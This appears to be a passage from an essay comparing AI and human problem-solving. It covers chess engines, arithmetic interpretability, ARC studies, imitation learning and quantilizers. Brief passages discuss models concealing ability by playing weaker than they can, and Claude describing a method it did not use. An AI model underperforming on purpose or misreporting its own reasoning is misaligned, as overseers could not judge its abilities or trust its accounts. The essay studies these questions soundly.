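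The way a question is asked can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, such as "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also checked directly which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Models often did better on the direct test, presumably because a model, like many people, can follow a grammatical rule without being good at answering questions about grammar.

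The philosopher Cameron Buckner has described a related double standard. As Millière and Rathkopf explain it, people define mental abilities by the human case and also exaggerate how good humans are at them, so a machine has to match an idealised person to be credited with them. The double standard also matters when people try to limit a system, because an exaggerated idea of human reasoning would make the system look further below human level than it is.

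Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs from the human one. They judge competence by how general and flexible a model's procedure is. They would call a model competent at addition if it had learned a procedure that works for any two numbers, even one unlike anything taught in schools. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would not qualify, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table.

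### Why the method still matters

Two pupils might both get full marks on their times tables up to 12. One has memorised the answers and the other knows how to multiply. Their teacher cannot tell them apart by their marks, but anyone who knows their methods can predict that only the second will be able to work out 13 times 14.

Shannon's type A program has a similar weakness. Suppose White captures Black's queen on the last move the program searches, and Black can take White's queen in return on the next move. The program stops before the recapture and counts White as a queen ahead. A programmer who understands the method can foresee this mistake without watching a game, but it might surprise somebody who knows only the program's results.

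Testers can try only a small share of the tasks a system might face, so they have to guess how it will do on the rest. Knowing how the system reasons helps them guess, which is the best reason to care about its method even if capability is the main concern. Method and capability are distinct but related, because a more general method will usually make a system more capable on problems nobody has tested.

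Similarity to humans can also help us predict how a system will perform outside a test. A driving examiner watches someone drive for less than an hour and then trusts them on thousands of other roads. This works reasonably well because people learn to drive in similar ways and tend to make familiar mistakes. A machine could drive the same route perfectly by a very different method and then fail on a road that no human would find difficult. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) challenge five human-centred assumptions in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, including the use of benchmarks originally meant for humans, although they accept that such assumptions are often useful.

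Millière and Rathkopf could agree with most of this. They recommend looking inside models as well as testing their behaviour, which would make little sense if the method did not matter. They object only to treating an unfamiliar method as a defect in itself. The remaining disagreement is about how much extra confidence a human-like method should give us. Such a method probably makes a system's mistakes easier to anticipate, since people have a lot of experience with human mistakes, but a system with predictable mistakes can still be superhuman.

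### Four combinations of method and level

Chess programs include an example of every combination. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe the two weaker programs below, which ran on early computers. "More human" here means only that the program examines selected lines of play instead of nearly all of them.

| | Level of an amateur | Superhuman level |
| --- | --- | --- |
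| More human method | A type B program on the IBM 704, which was a passable amateur | AlphaZero |
| Less human method | A type A program on the MANIAC I, which beat weak players | Deep Blue |

The MANIAC program played a simplified game on a six-by-six board and took 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side. The IBM program looked equally far ahead in the full game in eight minutes. Deep Blue and AlphaZero had much faster hardware and far better ways of judging positions, but each still belonged to the same broad type as one of these weaker programs. Somebody who knew only that a program searched selectively could not have predicted whether it would play like a passable amateur or beat Stockfish.

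## Do today's AI systems solve problems the way people do?

The programmers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero knew in outline how their programs chose a move, because they had designed the search. Nobody designed the steps a language model uses to add two numbers or solve a puzzle. Those steps develop during training, and researchers have to work them out afterwards. Researchers can look inside the model, ask it to explain its answer, or compare its mistakes and its effort with people's.

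### Adding 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1, and then three, five and one make nine, which gives 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, also answers 95, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that it gets there by running two processes side by side. One roughly estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

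To find this out, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable copy of the model out of *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then tested their explanation by changing features in the original model. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active when the model predicts the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

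Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method, including the carried 1, which is how people add but a poor guide to Claude's own method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic in its head without such help.

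Anyone who believed the explanation could look for the wrong mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59, but cannot make this mistake with 31 + 42 because nothing needs carrying. A system that combines a rough estimate with a last digit goes wrong when the estimate is more than five away from the true sum. If it estimated 36 + 59 as 102, it would answer 105 instead of 95, and if it estimated 31 + 42 as 67, it would answer 63 instead of 73.

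*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another method that schools do not teach. In three mid-sized models, each number corresponds to a position on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The models add by combining positions, using what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm. The basic idea is similar to a clock with ten hours instead of twelve, where moving nine hours forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Because the helix also rises, a position on it can represent a number's size as well as its last digit.

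Sometimes a model's method is more like a person's. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin, although it also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced Claude's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Claude's explanations of how it solved a problem are sometimes accurate too. Anthropic found that it did go through the steps it described for the square root of 0.64, but found no sign of any calculation when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number.

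Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only part of what happens. They also studied sums that the model answered at once, whereas newer models can write out long reasoning first. If the answer depends on those written steps, they are part of how the model solves the problem, so they may be a better guide to its method than an explanation the model gives afterwards.

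### Correct answers from unintended rules

The original ARC puzzles, which preceded ARC-AGI-3, each show a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, but a correct answer does not show which rule the solver used.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked three AI models to state their rules in words. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. They judged by hand whether each rule was the one the designers intended, and did the same for rules from people who had solved the puzzles in an earlier study.

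| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude's rule, which gave the right answer, was roughly to find the rarest numbers and take the second smallest of those. For example, if a row reads 3, 5, 8, the middle number, 5, is also the second smallest. If the first two colours change places, the row reads 5, 3, 8 and the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

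The gap between people and models may be smaller than it appears in the table. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be around 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, because people can describe an intended rule unclearly, but the true share could well be above 7 per cent.

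People also saw pictures, while the models in the table were given numbers. Unlike colours, numbers have an order, so people given numbers might have found some of the same shortcuts. Nobody has tested this. The models may also be unusually familiar with the number codes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that one model referred to "Green (3)" in its reasoning although its instructions did not mention colours. Since 3 does stand for green in ARC, the model was probably trained on a lot of ARC data.

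The models did much worse when they had to work from pictures, but their scores understated how often they found the intended rule. With programming tools, o3 stated that rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2 per cent.

A more basic problem is that the study relies on the models' own statements of their rules. Beger and colleagues checked a sample and found that the model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90 per cent of cases. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, especially when a strange rule predicts a wrong grid and the model produces that grid. But Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would also pass this test, because carrying the 1 does give 95.

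#### Applying the same rule ten times

A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it to other grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles of the same type, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked by hand that the examples were enough to identify every rule.

The best of the eight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. If it either understood a puzzle completely or not at all, it would solve all ten grids in 63 per cent of the puzzles and none in the rest. If its chance of success were 63 per cent on every grid, independently of the others, it would almost always solve at least one of the ten but hardly ever all of them. The actual results were in between:

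| | Puzzles with at least one correct grid | Puzzles with all ten correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete understanding or none | 63% | 63% |
| Independent 63% chance on each grid | almost 100% | 1% |
| Actual result | 93% | 23% |

So the model often solved some grids but not others. It might have had a partly correct rule, or had the correct rule but made mistakes applying it. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people, who would surely also make some careless mistakes over ten grids. They also tested only models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how consistent the leading commercial models of 2026 are.

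Another experiment suggests that the small number of examples was part of the problem, since fewer examples leave more wrong rules possible. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller model from scratch on these puzzles. It solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of cases when given three examples of each puzzle, and in 58.3 per cent when given 24.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B on different puzzles. Each comparison used two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and a third with a different one. At the most favourable point in the model, activity was more similar for the matching pair 73.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The result was almost the same for puzzles that looked alike, which suggests the model represents what has to happen to the objects and not only how the grids look. The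 researchers have not yet shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Two solvers can reach the same correct answer to a puzzle by different methods, but if they make the same mistake, they may have gone wrong in the same way. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of wrong answers that people and AI models gave to the original ARC puzzles and tried to reconstruct the rule behind each one.

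The researchers started with a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model then suggested small changes to the program that might produce a particular wrong answer. The researchers ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched that answer exactly. Suppose the correct rule is to pick the object with the rarest colour. If an altered program picks the rightmost object instead and produces the same wrong grid as a participant, the participant may also have picked the rightmost object.

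This worked for about half of the wrong answers, for both people and models. People's mistaken rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On the 400 puzzles with programs written by humans, the altered programs were 19.1 per cent shorter on average. The procedure itself tends to shorten programs, but when LeGris and colleagues used it to reproduce correct answers, it shortened them by only 5.2 per cent. About a fifth of the reconstructed human mistakes came from rules that fitted some but not all of the examples.

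LeGris and colleagues report that the models made the same kinds of mistake as people. They oversimplified, settled for rules that explained only part of the evidence and misjudged which features depended on which. How much they did so varied with how much they reasoned. The researchers compare this with *satisficing*, which means accepting a solution that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one.

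These results are compatible with those of Beger and colleagues. People and models could both stop at the first simple rule that seems to work, but differ in which rules are simple for them. For example, "second smallest" is an easy rule for a solver that receives the colours as numbers, but a very odd one for somebody who sees the colours.

However, LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs close to the correct one. If a model made a mistake completely unlike any a person would make, the search would probably miss it and leave it in the unexplained half. They also found a median of two different programs for each human mistake they could reproduce, and they point out that a program describes the final rule, not how someone arrived at it.

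A different type of puzzle gives a similar result. Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and eight models to choose the better explanation for events in short stories, in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. People chose correctly 82.5 per cent of the time on the questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong.

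Arthur takes this as evidence that the models reason about the stories instead of remembering the answers. It could also mean that some of the questions are bad. When people do no better than chance on a question, both of its explanations may be reasonable, and a model that picks the "wrong" one has not necessarily made a human mistake.

### Do hard problems take models longer?

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, and they write more of it for harder problems, much as people take more time. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how the neuroscientists Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko compared the models' output with people's thinking time. They gave seven kinds of problem to volunteers and models, timed the volunteers and counted the tokens the models wrote. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles took the most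 of both.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) cites correlations between how long people take to solve problems and how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 uses on them. Within a single kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57. When the averages for the seven kinds of problem were compared, it was 0.97. The second figure rests on only seven data points, and it mostly shows that the same kinds of problem are hard for people and models.

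Arthur's story questions are a tougher test because nothing in their form shows how difficult they are. After he allowed for the length of the questions, the correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so the amount of model reasoning accounted for 5 to 30 per cent of the variation in human time. The eighth model, DeepSeek-V3, is not a reasoning model and had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 has had extra training in reasoning, but the difference between the two models' correlations was too small to be reliable.

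#### What does the correlation mean?

Hu and Wang summarise three objections to the original study. Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote long passages even for sums like 2 + 2, and suspected that it had learned to be wordy. Y. Hu argued that the text a model writes may not reflect the computation that produces its answer. Dujmović compared people and models to birds and cars. Both take longer to travel farther, but this does not mean that they move in the same way.

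Hu and Wang have a fairly good answer to the first objection. They made arithmetic problems harder in four ways, such as adding a third number or requiring a carry. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger of the two models, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern in how much it wrote, which wordiness alone would not explain.

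Hu and Wang also ran the models at low, medium and high effort, and the match with human times barely changed. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the effort setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, and almost none for arithmetic, so the experiment was a weak test of whether more effort would change the match.

Dujmović's objection is harder to answer, and de Varda and colleagues largely accept it. They maintain that people and models distribute effort similarly, but they don't treat this as evidence that both use the same procedure. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of social media moderation decisions, likewise notes that systems with different internal workings can distribute effort similarly if each adapts to the task. For example, a schoolchild and a computer both need more steps to add longer numbers.

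How effort varies between attempts at the same problem may be better evidence of the method used. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) found that reasoning models write more when they get a problem wrong than when they get the same problem right. People show the opposite pattern, presumably because a person who is stuck often gives up and guesses, while a model keeps going. Averages over many attempts hide this difference because hard problems take both people and models longer.

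Developers often train a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's written reasoning, which can also weaken the match with people. Hu and Wang found that the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 for the original models to 0.34 for models trained to imitate them. The imitating models had learned to write long reasoning of the same form, but not to write more where people need more time.

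### Predicting people without being like them

One could also try to make a system human-like by training it on what people do. Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues did this with Centaur, a language model they fitted to people's choices in many psychology experiments. They describe it as a model of human cognition in *Centaur* (2024), a preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

Centaur can reproduce both people's average behaviour and the differences between them. In the two-step task, a participant's first choice affects which second choice becomes available, and the second choice may bring a reward. Some participants plan ahead using what they know about how the choices connect. Others repeat whatever worked last time, which is a worse strategy, and some mix the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's own runs of the task show a similar spread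 of strategies.

The same paper criticises the claim that Centaur shares human limits on memory. People can hold about three or four items in mind at once, and they forget them or mix them up. Centaur's equivalent is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. The window has no comparable limit, and Centaur does not forget what is in it.

A system can predict a limitation without having it. Suppose a psychologist reads a list of 20 words to a volunteer and wants to predict which ones the volunteer will forget. A computer program could do this quite well from the position of each word, since people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. The program would have all 20 words in its memory while it made the prediction.

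*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. It says that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think, and that the same approach would probably work on any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. This criticism may be too harsh if the aim is only to predict what people will do, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a system trained to choose as people do will also have people's weaknesses. Such a system could make human choices in the experiments it learned from and still have a far better memory than any participant.

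### Do systems become less human-like as they improve?

Human reasoning has some well-known weaknesses. If a pen and a notebook cost £1.10 together and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen, many people first think the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's models developed intuitive errors like this as they grew larger, but that the errors disappeared in ChatGPT. This might suggest that models become less human-like once they are good enough.

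But when a model stops making human mistakes, that is weak evidence that its method has become less human. If people typically get the same 80 out of 100 questions right, a model that gets all 100 right has to differ from them on 20, however it reasons. A person who learns to check their first thought also stops saying 10p, and we wouldn't conclude that their reasoning had become less human.

Comparisons that do not depend on wrong answers give mixed results. GPT-OSS-120B matched the effect that carrying has on people more closely than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did. In Arthur's experiment, it also correlated better with human times (0.55 compared with 0.41). But when Arthur ran the smaller model 25 times with different settings and averaged the results, its correlation also rose to 0.55, so some of the larger model's apparent advantage may come from less erratic output. GPT-OSS-20B also did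 better in the original comparison than a Qwen model with more than ten times as many parameters, so size alone does not determine how well a model matches people.

The ConceptARC results do not settle the question either. The most accurate model, o3, used unintended rules more often than Claude, the least accurate. But Gemini used them as often as o3 did and solved far fewer puzzles. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are now old.

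Whether a model has overtaken people can depend on how many attempts the people get. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports accuracy on ConceptARC of 91 per cent for people and 25 per cent for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues report 73 per cent for people, a figure that comes from the same earlier study but counts only first attempts. On its first attempt, o3 scores slightly above 73 per cent and well below 91 per cent.

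### Can people learn a machine's methods?

A method that seems unlike a human one may only be one that people haven't discovered yet. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so it could have found ideas that human players had missed.

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal workings and chose chess positions that illustrate them. They showed these positions to four top grandmasters, who became better at solving positions of this kind. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that humans don't yet have but can understand.

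Four people is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. The concepts researchers can extract are probably the easiest to teach, so AlphaZero may have others that no grandmaster could learn. Still, the experiment shows that top players can improve by studying concepts extracted from a machine, and it gives some support to Deutsch's view that people can understand anything a machine can.

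Claude's way of adding is even easier to learn. To add 47 and 38, a person can estimate that the sum is about 87, notice that 7 and 8 give a last digit of 5, and choose 85, the closest number to 87 that ends in 5. Most people could do this after a minute's practice, and some who are good at mental arithmetic may already do something similar.

Learning AlphaZero's concepts does not give a person its speed, so it would still be a much stronger player even if grandmasters understood every idea it had. And if developers allowed a system to use only methods that people use, the list of allowed methods would grow whenever someone learned a new one, even if they learned it from AlphaZero.

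## Does learning from human examples keep a system at human level?

*Imitation learning* trains an AI system to reproduce what people did in the same situation. Many people expect such a system to do no better than the people it copies, just as a student who copies a classmate's homework will not normally get a better mark than the classmate. If they are right, developers could keep a system at human level by training it only on human examples.

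This is reasonable when a system learns from one person, but an AI system usually learns from thousands or millions. A student who could see the whole class's homework might outscore every classmate by writing down the most common answer to each question, or by copying the history answers from the best history student and the algebra answers from the best algebra student.

### Maia, a chess program that imitates people

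The chess program Maia is probably the best example of a system that stays near a chosen human level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted AlphaZero's neural network and trained it on games between people on the website Lichess. They made nine versions, each from 12 million games between players of similar strength. Maia 1100 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, and Maia 1900 from players rated 1900 to 1999. (A lead of 200 rating points means winning roughly three games in four, and the average Lichess player had a rating of about 1525.)

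Maia predicts which move a person would make and plays the most likely one. It does not search through possible continuations, because even a small search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia's nine versions matched the human move in 46 to 53 per cent of positions, and each was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from.

The usual way to make a chess program weaker is to limit how far it looks ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried this with Stockfish, which matched human moves only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Every weakened version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, so it lost games without making typical beginners' mistakes. Maia does make such mistakes, and Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that even when a player makes a terrible blunder,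 such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

Several groups have since improved on Maia. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared all four programs on the same 884,049 positions:

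| Program | Human moves predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

No program can get close to 100 per cent on this test. As *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

However, Anderson and colleagues say that every version of Maia plays better than the people it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Estimates of the difference vary. In the tests of Allie, Maia performed like a player rated 1251 against opponents rated 1100, while *ChessArena* (2025) gives Maia 1100 a rating of about 1600 on real chess websites.

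### Beating everyone in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect directly by training language models on written records of Lichess games, excluding games by players above a certain rating. The training data contained only the moves and result of each game, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when it almost always chose the move it gave the highest probability. (Another passage in the paper gives about 1450.) By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 per cent against one rated 1000. A second model, which learned from players rated up to 1300, also reached about 1500.

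This happens because independent mistakes cancel out. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any single adviser. A majority of 101 such advisers would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

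A chess program trained on human games can do something similar without holding a vote. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A program that learns these percentages and picks moves in the same proportions will find the best move 40 per cent of the time. If it always picks the most common move instead, it will find the best move every time.

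Developers control this with a setting called the *temperature*, τ. In the usual formula, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the imaginary position, this gives:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move | Chance of each bad move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model with a temperature of 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its expected result is the average of its teachers' results. Allie's results fit this. When it picked moves in the proportions it had learned and tried to match its opponents' strength, it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100. So imitation can keep a program very close to a human level, as long as the program makes mistakes as often as people do. But the temperature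 is a single number, and anyone who can lower it may get a noticeably stronger player.

#### When the vote fails

Voting does not help when people make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall into the same trap, a program that always picks the most common move will fall into it every time.

A third model in the *Transcendence* experiments, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. *Transcendence* suggests that a 1000-rated player is a bit like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The players in this model's training data varied less in the moves they chose, which supports that explanation. However, variety could be measured only in positions that came up more than 100 times, and most positions in the middle of a game occur only once.

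Imitation alone also left Allie weaker than very strong players. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it chose moves with the probabilities it had learned from human games, and at 2260 when it always chose the likeliest move for a 2500-rated player. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then added a search that simulated about 50 continuations per move on average, with more in positions where a person would think for longer. This raised its performance to 2528, although it had still learned chess only from human games. They wanted Allie to match its opponents, so this result does not show how strong it would become with a much longer search.

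#### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated other ways a model can surpass the people in its training data. They invented many facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who were each right about some of the facts and wrong about others. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got only a fifth of the facts right and made unrelated mistakes, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly.

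Real people often share misconceptions, so their mistakes are related. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers comment on legal questions more often than cryptographers do, so the most common answer to a legal question may come from people who understand the law. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could be highly accurate even when each expert knew only a small part of the whole, as long as there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects.

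Abreu and colleagues add that a model may be able to combine facts that no single expert knows, as in the example of the soil fungus and the clogged filters.

None of this shows that imitation leads to abilities beyond those of all humans. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Their best models surpassed every player they learned from, but were only about as good as an average Lichess player.

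### Is predicting a text harder than writing it?

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting such text perfectly can take much more intelligence than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Somebody can write "8051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them. A model given only "8051" has to find its prime factors to predict the rest, which is harder. With much larger primes, anybody with a computer can still write the entry easily, but predicting the primes from their product becomes practically impossible.

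Ordinary text can have the same asymmetry. In a scientific paper, researchers report what happened in their experiment, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the method. People may also spend days revising an essay that a model has to predict one token at a time.

Like Centaur, a language model can learn to predict human errors without being prone to them. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone man by guessing his mistakes.

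Several commenters objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the task language models train on is "harder than being an actual human". One said that there is no upper limit to how well someone can do at being a human either, since more intelligent people are better at achieving their goals. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the more modest claim that people do not perform the prediction task perfectly, so training a system on it does not guarantee that the system will stop at human competence.

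In this form the argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that any particular model will get past human level. A model may be too small to learn the harder parts of the task, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't be able to factorise large numbers.

#### A strong player acting as a weak one

Maia-2 seems to resemble the actress. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. The aim was to learn whether the weak setting removes some of its chess knowledge or only changes how it uses that knowledge.

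Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from a chess model's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the playing rating the researchers set for the model. The model therefore still represented a threat even when it made a move that ignored it.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of Maia-2, which converts its internal activity into a move and contains 8.2 per cent of its parameters. At the weakest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. They had chosen positions that the model could already solve at its highest setting, so the retraining did not make it stronger than its previous best. But anyone who took its weak play as the limit of its ability would have greatly underestimated it, just as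 Turing's interrogator would underestimate a machine that made mistakes on purpose.

#### People against models at predicting text

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compares people and models on text from the web. It found that people's first guesses were right less often than those of even small models such as GPT-2-large. People were also worse at judging how likely the possible continuations were.

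*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people. It also notes that a system can be good at predicting the next token and still be bad at planning. GPT-2-large was much worse than people at most language tasks. A system can therefore be superhuman at its training task but not at the tasks people want it to do.

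### Learning from results instead of examples

*Reinforcement learning* rewards a system for good results, whether or not people would have reached them the same way. Suppose a winning chess move is one that no human would consider. A program that learns to predict human moves gets no credit for choosing it, but one that learns from the results of its games becomes more likely to play it again after trying it and winning.

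DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used both methods. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

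Chess allows a closer comparison because researchers have trained similar networks on human games and through self-play. Maia, which learned from human games, uses much the same type of network as Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that each Maia learned from 12 million games, and that Leela can go from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 by playing that many games against itself. The network design behind Maia-3 also made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger when it learned from Leela's own games, and helped Leela beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Leela also searches when it plays and Maia doesn't, so training does not account for the whole difference in strength.

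Developers train reasoning models on results too. A model attempts many problems in mathematics and programming, and a computer checks its answers or runs its code. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used this approach for DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025, and leading developers were still using reinforcement learning in 2026. These models start from human text, so they are more like AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero, but the training rewards a correct proof even if no person would have thought of it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that by 2024 the question of what a model could learn from human text alone had little practical importance, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

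Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. It is harder to reward a model for a good literature course, because somebody has to judge the quality. This may be partly why Mollick found Claude Fable 5.2 weakest in taste, judgment and editing. But human judges don't necessarily keep a system at human level, because people can often recognise a better joke or a clearer explanation than they could write themselves.

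### Quantilizers

A system can also pursue results while staying close to what people would do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind called a *quantilizer*. To illustrate the problem she wanted to solve, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the system chooses the most profitable action, it may cause a market crash, because its instructions don't penalize one.

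A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by how well they achieve the goal and keeps the best fraction q, measured by probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the person was to choose it. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of what the person might do.

If a person takes action a with probability p(a), a quantilizer takes it with probability p(a)/q when a is in the best fraction, and never when it is not. (An action on the boundary can count partly.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person. If c(a) is the harm the action causes, and is never negative, then:

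expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) · c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the person. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much harm on average. If a human trader causes an average of £5 of accidental damage a day, the quantilizer causes an average of no more than £500. The main attraction of the design is that this limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. A smaller q tends to give better results but a weaker guarantee, while q = 1 gives pure imitation.

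The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of what people would do. Even for chess, where researchers have recorded billions of human games, the best program predicts little more than half of people's moves. If the estimate makes a dangerous action look a thousand times more common than it is, the quantilizer may take it a thousand times more often than the guarantee allows.

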